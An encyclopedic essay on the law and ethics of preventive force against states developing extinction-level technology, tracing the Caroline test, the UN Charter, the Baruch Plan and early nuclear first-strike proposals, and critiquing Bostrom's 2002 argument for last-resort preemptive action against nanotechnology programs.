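# Preemptive force against states that develop extinction-level technology

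## Preemptive and preventive force: definitions, law and early proposals, 1945 to 2001

Since 1945 governments have had to deal with weapons that can destroy whole cities, and with the prospect of worse ones. A few writers have asked whether, when a state sets out to build something that could kill everybody, other states may attack it before it finishes. The best-known answer is from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), who argued in *Existential Risks* that if a state insisted on developing a technology likely to wipe out humanity, and all persuasion had failed, others could rightly stop it by force. More recently people have applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence, with data centers as the proposed targets. The idea is hard to reconcile with a much older body of law and ethics, under which a state may strike back, and may sometimes strike first, but may not attack a country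 for what it might do years from now.

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where the bad outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. He classifies risks by how many people they threaten and how badly. An existential risk is both global and final, which excludes a conventional world war, from which humanity could recover, and a genocide, which is final for its victims but local. He also treats probability as subjective, meaning the best estimate people can make with what they know at the time. The first atomic explosion, in 1945, was an existential risk by this definition, because there was some concern that it might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know that it could not have. A state could therefore go to war over a danger that never existed and still have been right, in Bostrom's sense, that there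 was a risk.

Preemptive force is a first strike against an attack that is about to happen, while preventive force is a first strike against a more distant danger. The philosopher Dipert (2021) defines a preventive war as an attack on a nation that has not attacked, in the reasonable belief that it will do so at some indefinite or non-immediate time. The usual example of preemption is Israel's attack on Egypt on 5 June 1967. In the previous three weeks, Egypt had massed troops in the Sinai, expelled the United Nations force stationed there and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and its president had announced that the goal in a war would be Israel's destruction. The standard example of prevention is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

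Writers and governments use the two words loosely. Bostrom writes "preemptive" where a lawyer would mostly say "preventive", as did the US government in its 2002 security strategy. The difference matters because nearly all the legal permission that exists is for preemptive force.

### The Caroline test and the UN Charter

The legal test for striking first comes from a small raid near Niagara Falls in 1837, when British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American ship that had been supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, told the British government that to justify the raid it would have to show a need for self-defense that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". He added that the force used had to stay within the limits of that need. Lawyers have treated these two requirements, necessity and restraint, as the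 customary standard ever since.

A development program fails this test almost by definition, because a state that needs five years to build a weapon leaves its neighbors ample time to deliberate and usually some choice of means.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 restricted the use of force further. Article 2(4) bars member states from using or threatening force against another state's territory or political independence. The main exception is Article 51, which preserves a state's inherent right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". States must report their actions to the Security Council immediately, and the right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Read literally, Article 51 gives a state no right to act before an attack has occurred. Most lawyers read it less strictly, by combining it with Webster's formula. In the Lieber Institute's *Israel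 (and the United States) vs. Iran* (2025), Terry Gill, an emeritus professor of military law, writes that there is broad agreement that a state may act on clear evidence of an attack coming in the reasonably near future. He adds that a handful of states and experts would drop the time limit where the feared attack involves terrorism or weapons of mass destruction.

Gill thinks this last step would make self-defense nearly the same as preventive war. Even if the timing requirement is relaxed, he argues, there should be persuasive evidence that the adversary is able to launch a serious attack in the foreseeable future, that it has taken concrete steps toward doing so, and that nothing else would stop it. He also doubts that the law could develop a new exception for weapons programs. The ban on force is a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that nearly all states would have to accept any change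 to it, and past strikes on reactors have not led them to accept such an exception. Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany reach much the same view of the law in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War* (2025), even though they are defending an Israeli attack on nuclear sites. They see good reason to call force against a non-imminent threat unlawful, and base their defense on the claim that a war was already under way.

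The best legal case on the other side starts from the observation that by the time an attack is imminent, it can be too late to act. Thomas Oakley, a retired US military lawyer, makes this case in the Lieber Institute's *Through the Looking Glass, Again* (2026). He reads Webster's test as one of necessity, with imminence as only one sign of it. A state may be working toward a position in which it is too dangerous to attack. Its opponents' last real chance to act then comes well before any attack is near, and a rule that makes them wait in effect forbids them from ever acting. Oakley would permit force when an adversary has threatened or committed an armed attack or something tantamount to one, alternatives have failed or are impracticable, and competent intelligence indicates that a response is needed now. He thinks a weapons program itself begins to meet the first condition when the arsenal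 could threaten another state's existence and the state building it has both the intent and the capability to use it.

Oakley's argument about closing windows is a good one, and it applies especially to technologies that nobody could stop once they exist. But his test still requires a threatened attack. A government might develop an extinction-level technology for profit, prestige, research or fear of somebody else, with no wish to harm anyone, and the danger might lie entirely in an accident. Even this permissive reading of self-defense therefore does not easily cover the case that worries people most.

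Preventive force is lawful only if the Security Council authorizes it. Under Articles 39 to 42 of the United Nations Charter, the Council can declare something a threat to the peace and impose measures such as economic sanctions. It can take military action if it considers that those measures would be inadequate or have proved so. The Council can act even when no attack is imminent, but it needs nine of its fifteen votes, with none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) voting against. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement, but not when it votes on force. A permanent member could therefore block the Council from acting if it, or a close ally, were developing the dangerous technology.

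Other governments may also tolerate a state's illegal use of force. Gill cites the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962 and NATO's use of force over Kosovo in 1999, which many governments tolerated even though neither had a clear legal basis. He thinks other states will tolerate such acts only where there was virtually no prospect of a negotiated settlement and the force stayed within what the emergency required. These two limits closely resemble the moral conditions for war.

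### Last resort, proportionality and legitimate authority

Just war theory is the branch of ethics concerned with justifying some wars while limiting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *War* lists the theory's usual conditions for going to war: just cause, legitimate authority, right intention, reasonable prospect of success, proportionality and last resort. Three of these matter most when the target is a development program.

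Last resort means that no less harmful way of achieving the aim is available. A program that will take years leaves time for negotiation, inspection, sanctions and bribes, and an attacker has to explain why none of them would have worked. There is no fixed period for which a state must keep trying. Walzer points out in *Just and Unjust Wars* that in 1967 the makeup of the two armies limited how long Israel could wait. Egypt could keep its regulars on the border indefinitely, while Israel had called up reservists and could not keep them in uniform for long. The deadline is harder to see when the threat is a program, because outsiders have to guess when it is too late for diplomacy, mostly from intelligence about work that the other side is hiding.

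Proportionality compares the harm that a war does with the harm that it averts. Since nobody knows either in advance, the comparison has to use expected values. Let *p* be the chance that the program ends in catastrophe if nobody acts, *q* the chance that remains after a strike, *L* the loss in a catastrophe and *H* the expected harm of the strike and everything that follows from it. In the simplest version the strike is proportionate only if

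(*p* − *q*) × *L* > *H*.

For an ordinary weapons program, *L* is large but limited, *p* is uncertain, and *H* is nearly certain, because people die in air strikes and wars spread. A preventive attacker therefore causes nearly certain deaths to avert speculative ones. If *L* is instead the extinction of eight billion people, a strike that lowered its probability from 2% to 1% would save an expected 80 million lives, more than most wars have killed. Very small probabilities can then appear to justify very large wars, and there is no track record from which to estimate those probabilities. A strike may not even make *q* smaller than *p*, since the bombed government may restart its program in secret and with more urgency.

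According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, most philosophers would weight harms by who is responsible for them and by whether the attacker intends or merely foresees them, rather than simply count them. This weighting tends to count against prevention. Walzer objects to preventive war on such grounds. He argues that soldiers who stand ready to invade are already instruments of somebody's aggression, whereas the people killed in a preventive attack were going about entirely legitimate activities. Dipert, who defends some preventive wars, suspects that most of the intuition against them comes from doubts about what the attacker can know. If he is right, good enough evidence would remove the objection, but on Walzer's view some of it would remain, because the engineers in a laboratory have threatened no one, however dangerous their work is.

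Legitimate authority is the requirement that whoever goes to war be entitled to do so. A state defending its own territory easily meets this condition, but it is much less clear who is entitled to act for humanity, particularly against the wishes of most of the governments that represent it. The Stanford entry holds that only proportionality and last resort are strictly necessary, and that a war which fails every other condition, including this one, might still be permissible as the least awful option. Anyone who thinks that one state may act alone to prevent extinction needs something like this view.

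Walzer found the Caroline test too strict and proposed replacing imminent attack with a standard he called sufficient threat. It requires a manifest intent to injure, active preparation that makes the intent a positive danger, and a situation in which waiting greatly magnifies the risk. He thought it unlikely that Egypt meant to start the war in 1967, but still judged Israel's first strike a clear case of legitimate anticipation. A dangerous research program might meet the third condition and perhaps the second, but intent to injure is again the obstacle. Walzer also wrote that the military preparations of an ordinary arms race do not count as a threat unless they break a limit the parties have agreed on, formally or tacitly. This bears on everything proposed since 1945, because a treaty can make a laboratory's work count as a threat when it otherwise would not.

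### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a treaty of that sort within a year of Hiroshima. The proposal started from the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer wrote for the State Department in March 1946. They had concluded that inspectors alone could not stop countries from using their atomic industries to make weapons. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Waqar Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes their plan for a new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, which would own all the world's fissionable raw material and hold a monopoly on every activity with military uses. The authority would spread its reactors and laboratories across many countries so that no state would be the only one able to make bombs if the arrangement collapsed.

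Bernard Baruch, the financier who represented the United States on the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented a revised version on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Atomic Archive, 1946) reproduces his speech. The Authority would own or manage all atomic work potentially dangerous to world security, and would license and inspect the rest. Baruch said this would make cheating easier to catch, because if only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant, anyone else running one would be an unambiguous warning, and inspectors would not have to work out what the owner intended. Once the controls and punishments were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

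Baruch's own main addition was punishment, which he called the heart of the matter. He wanted penalties to be as immediate and certain as possible for offenses ranging from possessing a bomb to operating a dangerous project without a license. He also wanted to prevent permanent members of the Security Council from using their vetoes to shield offenders, because "to delay may be to die", as he told the commission. He estimated that a country starting from nothing might need several years to produce a bomb, but a country that seized an Authority plant on its own soil could do it in twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

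Accounts of the plan often make it more explicitly violent than Baruch's speech was. He spoke of "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", of enforceable sanctions and, in passing, of "preventive action", but he did not say that anyone would bomb a violator. Zaidi and Dafoe describe the plan as including the possibility of atomic attack on violators, which is a fair guess at where sanctions against a defiant great power would have led. Baruch proposed that a body acting for the nations of the world should be able to punish a state for building something, before that state had used it or threatened to. This had two large advantages over a lone strike. Violators would have broken a limit they had accepted, and whoever punished them would have had the authority to do so.

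The Soviet Union did not accept the limit. Five days after Baruch's speech, its delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would ban atomic weapons and require states to destroy existing ones within three months of its taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. According to the US Department of Energy's history on its OSTI site, Gromyko wanted governments to consider measures for checking compliance only after the ban was in force. The United States wanted the Soviet Union to submit to control before any American disarmament. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position in the next six months.

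The Soviet Union had good reason to object to the order of the steps. Baruch's plan began with a survey of raw materials, which would have forced the Soviet Union to reveal secrets while the United States gave up very little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto, since the United States could have withdrawn after the early stages having given up almost nothing. At the end of December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report that contained Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Holloway (2020) notes in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that the plan went no further because of the Soviet veto in the Security Council.

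The plan would probably have failed even without the clause on punishment, and Zaidi and Dafoe judge its failure overdetermined. By the middle of 1946 the American administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet government was doing the same while trying to learn what it could about the American program. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement possible or even desirable. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the veto, which both delegations fought hard over, probably had no strategic value. The only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would have been the threat of war, and no voting rule could have made that threat safe to carry out.

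### Russell's ultimatum and von Neumann's first strike

There was no agreement in prospect, and everyone expected the American atomic monopoly to be temporary, so some people asked why the United States should not use that threat anyway. The most prominent was the British philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later led campaigns for nuclear disarmament. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946, he called for an international government with a monopoly of serious weapons. If the Soviet Union would not join willingly, he thought the other powers should put pressure on it, even at the risk of war, and he was fairly sure that it would then give in.

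That was an ultimatum with terms the Soviet Union could accept. People later attributed blunter statements to Russell. In November 1948 he spoke at Westminster School in London and described three possibilities: a war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, a war after it had them, or submission. Newspapers reported that he had called for an attack. He protested, and in the early 1950s he dismissed the story that he had ever supported preventive war as a Communist invention. But in 1959 he told the BBC interviewer John Freeman that the story was entirely true. He said he had hoped the Soviet government would yield, but that nobody can make such a threat without being prepared to have the bluff called. On this evidence, Russell recommended threatening war to secure international control and accepted that the threat might have to be carried out, but the evidence that he wanted a surprise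 attack is poor.

William Poundstone's 1992 book *Prisoner's Dilemma* presents John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who had worked on the bomb and helped to found game theory, as an advocate of a surprise first strike on the Soviet Union. The usual evidence is a remark that the journalist Clay Blair printed in *Life* magazine in February 1957, shortly after von Neumann's death, and dated to 1950. In it von Neumann asks why anyone prepared to bomb the Soviets tomorrow should not do it today, and why anyone prepared to do it at five o'clock today should not do it at one. Von Neumann held hawkish views, and told a Senate committee in 1955 that he had been more militaristic than most. But he left no worked-out public argument for a first strike, so his reasons must largely be inferred. If Blair's date is right, the remark also came after the first Soviet test of August 1949,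 when a strike could no longer have kept the Soviets from getting the bomb and could only have stopped their arsenal from growing.

An ultimatum is easier to justify under the conditions for a just war than a surprise attack, because it gives the other side a way out and lets the state that issued it claim afterwards that force was its last resort. A surprise attack offers no way out, since its military advantage depends on the target not expecting it. But an ultimatum also warns the target, which can then hide its program, disperse it or strike first. The legal difference between the two is smaller, since Article 2(4) of the UN Charter covers threats as well as attacks. American officials took the more violent option seriously enough to consider preventive war in NSC-68, a policy paper of April 1950, which recommended against it.

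A third proposal from those years gets much less attention, though it comes closest to the kind of case Bostrom had in mind. In October 1949 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, both advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission, wrote a short dissent on the hydrogen bomb, which they regarded as a danger to humanity. They wanted the United States to invite all nations to pledge not to build it. They thought that other countries could probably detect a test, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs gave the United States adequate means of military retaliation if someone produced or used the new weapon. Under this proposal, building a hydrogen bomb would have been grounds for an attack, even if no one used it. President Truman chose to go ahead with the bomb instead. The United States tested one in 1952, and the Soviets followed.

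Russell feared that an uncontrolled arms race would end in war, but so far it has not. By Zaidi and Dafoe's figures, the American and Soviet arsenals grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959, without a nuclear exchange. This is some evidence against the case for striking early, but it is weaker than it looks, because the world may have run a large risk and been lucky. In 2002, Bostrom still held that all-out nuclear war had been a substantial possibility, with consequences that might have been permanent.

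### Nanotechnology and the reward for striking first

Bostrom was most concerned about nanotechnology. In 1986 the American engineer K. Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about molecule-sized machines that could build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Drexler expected enormous benefits, but he also saw that a machine that copies itself using ordinary matter might spread like a bacterium with no natural enemies and consume living things, an outcome that became known as "gray goo". No such machine existed, and the chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that none could. Bostrom nevertheless put the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first in his rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly go extinct, ahead of nuclear war and badly programmed superintelligence, an AI system far better than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He worried less about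 accidents, because careful engineers could design against them.

Two features made the prospect worse than the atomic one. First, Bostrom thought that a destructive replicator would be considerably easier to make than a defense against it, such as the global immune system that Drexler had suggested and called an active shield. There would probably be a period, therefore, when anybody who had the technology could do terrible damage and nobody could stop them. Second, the methods of control proposed in 1946 would not work. Baruch's Authority was to have controlled uranium and thorium, which are mined, and large plants, which inspectors can find, but nanotechnology would need no rare isotopes or big factories.

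Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, concluded that people should not build such things at all. His essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in April 2000, covered genetic engineering and robotics as well as nanotechnology. He argued that these technologies differed from nuclear weapons because they could replicate and small groups could use them. He called for "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous lines of research and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Joy discussed the Baruch Plan and accepted that checking compliance would take inspection on an unprecedented scale. He hoped that a strong code of ethics among scientists would help. He did not propose attacking countries that refused, which left a gap, since relinquishment protects nobody if one capable state declines to take part.

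The physicist Mark Gubrud had already considered what would happen between states that did not relinquish the technology. In "Nanotechnology and International Security", a paper presented at a Foresight Institute conference in 1997, he argued that a military balance built on nanotechnology would be far less stable than the nuclear one. This is largely because a country with self-copying factories could multiply its weapons very quickly, so a small lead could become decisive. To illustrate, if two rivals each doubled their stock of weapons every day, the one that started three days earlier would always have eight times as many as the other. Neither could safely pause. The leader would have reason to attack before its rival found a way to catch up, and the rival would have reason to attack before the gap in absolute numbers grew.

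In 2002 Bostrom made an argument of this form using two terms from nuclear strategy. Arms race instability means that each competitor's dominant incentive is to keep adding weapons. Crisis instability means that, once a confrontation begins, the dominant incentive is to strike first. Nuclear weapons turned out to be fairly stable in a crisis, because a country that could hide some of its missiles in submarines could always retaliate and so had no need to strike first. In Gubrud's view, two balanced nanotechnology powers could not count on being able to retaliate, and would keep building weapons until some crisis set off a war that might destroy everyone.

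Gubrud was predicting that rivals would be tempted to strike first, not advocating preventive war. He regarded the temptation as part of the danger and as a reason for arms control. But his prediction could also support the case for preventive war, because if the race is likely to end in catastrophe, an early war against a single developer may look less destructive than waiting for two of them to fight. Bostrom was not hopeful that governments would set up a security system in time. He observed that people had predicted the nuclear arms race too, and it had happened anyway.

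## Bostrom's 2002 argument, step by step

The case for force takes up seven paragraphs near the end of *Existential Risks*, in a section called "Retain a last-resort readiness for preemptive action". Just before that section, Bostrom calls for an international framework to share the cost of reducing existential risks, and explains why one might not work. Safety from extinction is a global public good, and governments are likely to provide too little of it because everyone benefits, including those who pay nothing. National laws against a dangerous technology achieve little if a few less scrupulous countries keep developing it. Paying those countries to stop may also fail, because a state whose signature everybody needs can keep raising its price, and the treaty may collapse even though every state would be better off with it.

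He concludes that a powerful state or a coalition may sometimes have to act without general consent, and may have to act first.

### The assembler scenario

Bostrom argues from a hypothetical case. A leading laboratory has just built an assembler, a machine that can make a wide range of objects to atomic precision from a design, chemicals and energy. People can already predict that self-copying machines able to destroy the biosphere will be much easier to build than a defense against them. Plans for such machines may be on the internet. Most of the research behind the assembler, apart from the last few stages, has been published, so laboratories elsewhere will probably soon have their own.

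He thinks one can confidently predict that the technology will then reach "rogue nations", hate groups and perhaps eventually lone psychopaths, and that sooner or later somebody will release a replicator. He had used similar reasoning about nuclear weapons in August 1997, in *Hanson antiproliferation method?*, a message to an internet mailing list. He answered people who had defended a right to own a nuclear bomb by arguing that each bomb could kill more than a million people, and that probably more than one owner in a million would use it, so everyone would die.

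A single person with a replicator could cause extinction. If each holder has an independent one-in-a-million chance of ever releasing one, the chance that someone will is about 0.01% with a hundred holders and 63% with a million. The near-certainty in the scenario therefore depends on the technology spreading very widely. If only a few governments had assemblers and guarded them closely, an attack by a lone madman would be much less likely, although the governments might still fight each other.

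Broken into steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. An assembler exists, dangerous replicators are much easier to build than a defense against them, and the knowledge is spreading.
2. If the technology spreads unchecked, somebody will eventually use it to destroy the biosphere.
3. The only way to prevent this is to stop the spread until reliable defenses are in place.
4. Stopping the spread requires regulation of assemblers, with thorough monitoring, in every country that could build them.
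5. Some countries may refuse to take part, even after the others have tried everything they can to persuade them.
6. Only force, or the threat of force, would then bring those countries in.
7. The need to prevent the destruction of humanity overrides the usual moral rule against violating a state's sovereignty.
8. A state that goes ahead without sufficient regulation commits an act of aggression, because of the risk it imposes on everyone else.

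Conclusion: a powerful state or coalition may strike first to make the refusing state comply, and has a responsibility to do so.

Steps 1 to 6 are factual claims that Bostrom mostly stipulates. That is legitimate in a thought experiment, and once they are granted, the conclusion is hard to resist. Anyone who rejects it must hold that a state's sovereignty matters more than everyone's survival, including that of its own citizens. The argument is a much weaker guide to a real crisis, where nobody can stipulate that persuasion has failed for good or that the technology will certainly leak.

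Just war theory is mostly about when states may fight, but Bostrom goes further and describes action in this extreme case as a responsibility that states must not abandon. On this view, a government that agreed with him about the danger but stayed out of the war would be doing something wrong.

The regulation Bostrom has in mind would temporarily limit what countries did with assemblers rather than ban the technology, and the coalition would use force to make a government accept those limits. In form this is closer to Russell's ultimatum than to a surprise attack. But bombing a laboratory does not put inspectors in the country. If the government still refused after the first strike, the coalition would have to keep bombing or occupy the country, and Bostrom does not discuss either.

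### Risk as a form of aggression

The last two steps are separate moral arguments, though Bostrom combines them. The necessity argument applies whether or not the target has done anything wrong. Firefighters use the same reasoning when they blow up a house to stop a city from burning, even if its owner is blameless. Bostrom states this argument more bluntly early in the paper, writing that deference to another country's sovereignty is "not a legitimate excuse" for standing by when humanity's survival is at stake. Under the aggression argument, the target is a wrongdoer, so the coalition is responding to an offense rather than starting a war.

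Older tests for striking first require a threatened attack or an intent to injure, and a state that builds assemblers for profit or prestige shows neither. Bostrom's second argument therefore relies on the risk the state creates rather than its intent. He grants that the state may not have begun open violence, but holds that merely deciding to go ahead without sufficient regulation "must be interpreted as an act of aggression", because it endangers the rest of the world more than "firing off several nuclear missiles in random directions" would.

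The man in the comparison fires his missiles in random directions and therefore does not intend to hit anyone in particular. Nearly everybody would still agree that others may use force to stop him. So people accept defensive force against recklessness, at least when the recklessness is extreme enough.

A rough calculation shows how extreme this is. Suppose "several" means five, and each warhead kills everyone within an area of 100 square kilometers, which is about right for one megaton. The Earth's surface is 510 million square kilometers, so five missiles landing at random would kill, on average, about one person in a million, or about 6,000 people in 2002. A program with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody carries the same expected number of deaths. The figure should be higher if the missiles might also set off a nuclear war.

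The assembler program in the scenario is vastly more dangerous than a few stray missiles, so the comparison holds there, but it also covers far less dangerous projects. If a state becomes an aggressor by imposing more risk than a few stray missiles would, any project with a chance of extinction above about one in a million might qualify. Bostrom's own list of hazards includes particle accelerator experiments. He says that the feared outcomes seem impossible on the best current theories, but adds that physicists run such experiments because they don't know what will happen. A nervous neighboring state could easily put the chance above one in a million. The comparison gives good reason to think that reckless development can wrong other people, but it is a poor guide to when they may go to war over it.

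The comparison also leaves out two differences. A missile kills people directly, whereas most of the danger in the scenario comes from third parties who get hold of the technology later, which the developing state might be able to prevent. Firing missiles at random also benefits nobody, while Bostrom says in a footnote that nanotechnology has huge potential for medicine, the environment and the economy. People ordinarily tolerate some risk from useful activities.

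The state's offense is also unclear. The scenario concerns countries that refuse to sign up to the coalition's regulation, but the claim about aggression concerns countries that develop the technology without sufficient regulation. A state could refuse to sign and still guard its laboratories as carefully as any coalition member. Such a state would be hard to call an aggressor, although the coalition might reasonably reply that it could not know how careful the state was without monitoring.

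The country that built the first assembler did so before any international regulation existed, and other laboratories are close behind because much of the research leading up to the machine is in the open literature. By the standard Bostrom applies to latecomers, this country has already put the world at risk. It would presumably also lead the coalition, and the regulation would let members keep using assemblers within limits. A government invited to join on those terms might object much as the Soviet government did in 1946, when the United States proposed controls that left it holding the only atomic bombs. Bostrom treats refusal as irresponsible, and some of it would be, but part of it might be ordinary distrust of a rival with a head start.

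The phrase "act of aggression" also appears in the UN Charter, under which the Security Council determines whether one has occurred. Bostrom's claim would not make a strike lawful, so it is best read as a moral claim about what states should be ready to treat as aggression.

### The limits, and the case for preparing the public

Bostrom limits the argument to cases where failing to act would "with high probability" lead to existential catastrophe and where all efforts at persuasion have failed. The intervention should be decisive enough to reduce the threat to an acceptable level, but no larger than necessary.

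These are real limits, but none of them is a test of proportionality. Bostrom asks for the least force that will reduce the threat to an acceptable level, but does not ask whether that force might do too much harm. The omission makes little difference in his scenario, because almost any war is better than the death of everyone. It would matter a great deal in a less certain case, because his rule sets no upper limit on force. If only an invasion would make the threat acceptable, the rule allows an invasion, and he does not say what level of threat is acceptable.

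Bostrom also suggests, tentatively, that it "may even be appropriate" to compensate the people of the country attacked, since many of them will bear little or no responsibility for what their leaders did. This fits the necessity argument better than the aggression argument, because people harmed for the sake of everyone else have a claim on those who benefit, even when the harm was justified. Compensation would not help anyone killed in the strike.

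Bostrom published the argument in advance for a political reason. Democracies find it hard to act without some public support, and the public usually wants evidence of a danger before it supports a war. But the first clear demonstration of an extinction-level technology might cause human extinction. He therefore argues that people need to recognize the moral aspects of the situation before it arises.

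This is a sensible point about democracies, but a public that agrees beforehand to support a war without a visible demonstration gives up the check that would most easily expose a false alarm. Governments that might become targets can also read the argument, and could respond by hiding their laboratories or working faster. Bostrom seems to have had a similar worry. In a note to this passage, he writes that planning for nanotechnology becomes even harder once one considers how ideas spread when people advocate them at various times.

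### Who decides, at what probability, and against whom

Bostrom does not say who should decide that the conditions hold. The actor in the text is "a powerful nation or a coalition of states", which means that the attacker judges its own case. He was more specific in 1997, when he wrote in *Re: Hanson antiproliferation method?* that the only realistic candidates for enforcing peace in the foreseeable future were the United Nations and a coalition led by the United States. He doubted that most people would accept the Americans in that role in the long run, and preferred a reformed UN in which each power had influence roughly in proportion to its real strength.

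If several states each decide for themselves, the most alarmed one will act, even if all the others think it is mistaken. Bostrom later called this the unilateralist's curse. The 2002 argument's only protection against it is the requirement that catastrophe be highly probable.

That demand is hard to apply without a number. Elsewhere in the paper he says that it would be misguided to put the overall probability of existential disaster below 25%, and that even 1% would merit very serious attention. But those figures concern how much people should worry about all existential risks together, not when a government should attack over one of them. A high probability is also harder to reach than it sounds. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a state builds the technology, the state then loses control of it, somebody chooses to use it, and no defense is ready in time. If each of these has an 80%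 chance given the ones before it, the chance of catastrophe is only 41%.

The probability is also subjective, so in practice it is the attacker's best estimate. Bostrom warns in the same paper that such estimates may be skewed, because he suspects that people overrate scenarios that make good stories, which films and novels have made familiar, and underrate dull ones in which humanity dies out without a struggle. A coalition striking a rogue state's laboratory just in time makes a very good story, so by his advice a government should somewhat lower its estimate of how likely that scenario is.

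The paper does not discuss what to do if the refusing state has nuclear weapons. This is a serious gap, because several of the countries most able to build an assembler had nuclear weapons. Bostrom thinks the climatic effects of a large nuclear war are too poorly understood to rule out extinction. A strike on such a country could therefore cause the kind of catastrophe it was meant to prevent.

Bostrom had heard a version of this objection in September 1997, when he put forward several points in *Goo prophylaxis* on which he thought the mailing list had nearly reached agreement. One was that, ethics aside, a nanotechnology power would gain by eliminating its competitors if it could. Peter McCluskey, another list member, replied in *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (1997) that this held only if the attacker could reliably predict the outcome. An attacker unsure of its opponent's hidden defenses would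 have to reckon with a powerful survivor that now had more reason to destroy it. McCluskey wrote that only omniscient powers should feel confident about striking first. In the 2002 version, Bostrom calls for the intervention to be decisive, which assumes that the attacker can make it so.

### How the argument fits the rest of the paper

Near the end of the paper, Bostrom proposes a general rule for moral action, which he calls maxipok. The rule is to maximize the probability of an okay outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. It is at least the right test for a strike on a nuclear power, because it requires the strike to reduce the risk from the technology by more than it adds to the risk of a war that ends civilization.

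Maxipok gives no weight to disasters from which humanity could recover. Bostrom notes that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk. Taken alone, maxipok would justify such a war, with many millions of deaths, in return for a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction. Bostrom avoids this result by calling maxipok a rule of thumb and not an absolute principle, since there are clearly other moral objectives. The case for force does not depend on maxipok, because most moral views that give any weight to consequences will favor a strike that would prevent a highly probable catastrophe. Maxipok starts to matter when someone extends the argument to small probabilities, which Bostrom does not do in this section of his paper.

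Bostrom's views on technology bans imply that even a successful strike would only delay the danger. He thinks it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least while the world has many independent powers and limited surveillance. Bans on such technologies get violated, and with self-copying machines a single violation could be fatal.

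Bostrom accepts this, since in his scenario the coalition needs to hold back the spread only until defenses are ready. This is a case of what he calls differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. A strike is therefore worth little unless somebody is making good progress on the defense. If each strike sets a program back three years and the defense takes fifteen, the coalition will need about five strikes, probably against better-hidden laboratories each time. In the section on force, Bostrom does not say how long the defense would take.

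An air force would also have trouble finding assemblers, for the same reasons that they are so frightening. The knowledge is public and the equipment need not be large. A technology that needs big, conspicuous plants is much easier to bomb, but it is also easier to inspect, so peaceful control has a better chance of working. Force looks most useful when a technology is still confined to a few visible places and the state that owns them will not let inspectors in. The assembler scenario might pass through such a stage, because the last few steps of the research are not yet public, but the stage would probably be short.

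The coalition also could not try to suppress the technology forever. Bostrom counts a world government that permanently stopped technological progress as an existential disaster, because humanity would never reach its potential, and he lists a repressive global regime as another. An alliance able to monitor every laboratory on Earth and attack any country that objected would have much of what such a regime needs.

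Hal Finney, a programmer on the 1997 mailing list, had argued to Bostrom that a power which began by attacking its rivals would find further attacks easier, would have to crack down on protest at home, and could end as the worst tyranny imaginable. In *Re: Goo prophylaxis* (1997), Bostrom agreed that this would be a very bad outcome, and took it as another reason to make sure that no totalitarian state was ever in a position to strike first successfully. His reply covers attackers who are already tyrants, but doesn't answer Finney's point that the attack itself might turn other people into tyrants.

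Two sections later, in the passage hardest to reconcile with unilateral force, Bostrom says that existential risks make it advisable to shift security policy gradually from national security through unilateral strength to an integrated international system that can prevent arms races. The two recommendations are compatible if force is a stopgap for a crisis that arrives before the system exists, and he seems to have meant it this way, since the heading includes the words "last-resort". They could still conflict in practice. A country that stays ready to attack others over their research will find it harder to persuade them to pool their security, and an actual attack might end the effort. But the threat of force could also help create the system, because states would gain less by holding out for better terms.

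Bostrom's view of AI at the time also limits how far the argument applies. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among sudden extinction risks, yet he thought it desirable to get superintelligence early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and shorten the vulnerable period between the first replicators and the defense against them. Getting nanotechnology first, in his view, would do little to make superintelligence safer. If he was right, a strike that delayed superintelligence might well have increased the total risk. People who now apply the argument to AI keep its structure but need a different judgment about the technology.

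### When Bostrom wrote it

The argument's main idea predates both the September 11 attacks and the American debate about Iraq. In his 1997 reply to Finney, Bostrom described a dominant coalition open to everyone willing to cooperate, which he hoped would be most of the world, perhaps excluding some rogue states and possibly China. The coalition would force the others to cooperate or give up their military power. It would dissolve their armed forces and do whatever it took to keep dangerous nanotechnology out of their hands, but it would not exterminate their populations. The 2002 version is more restrained, since a refusing state would only have to accept regulation.

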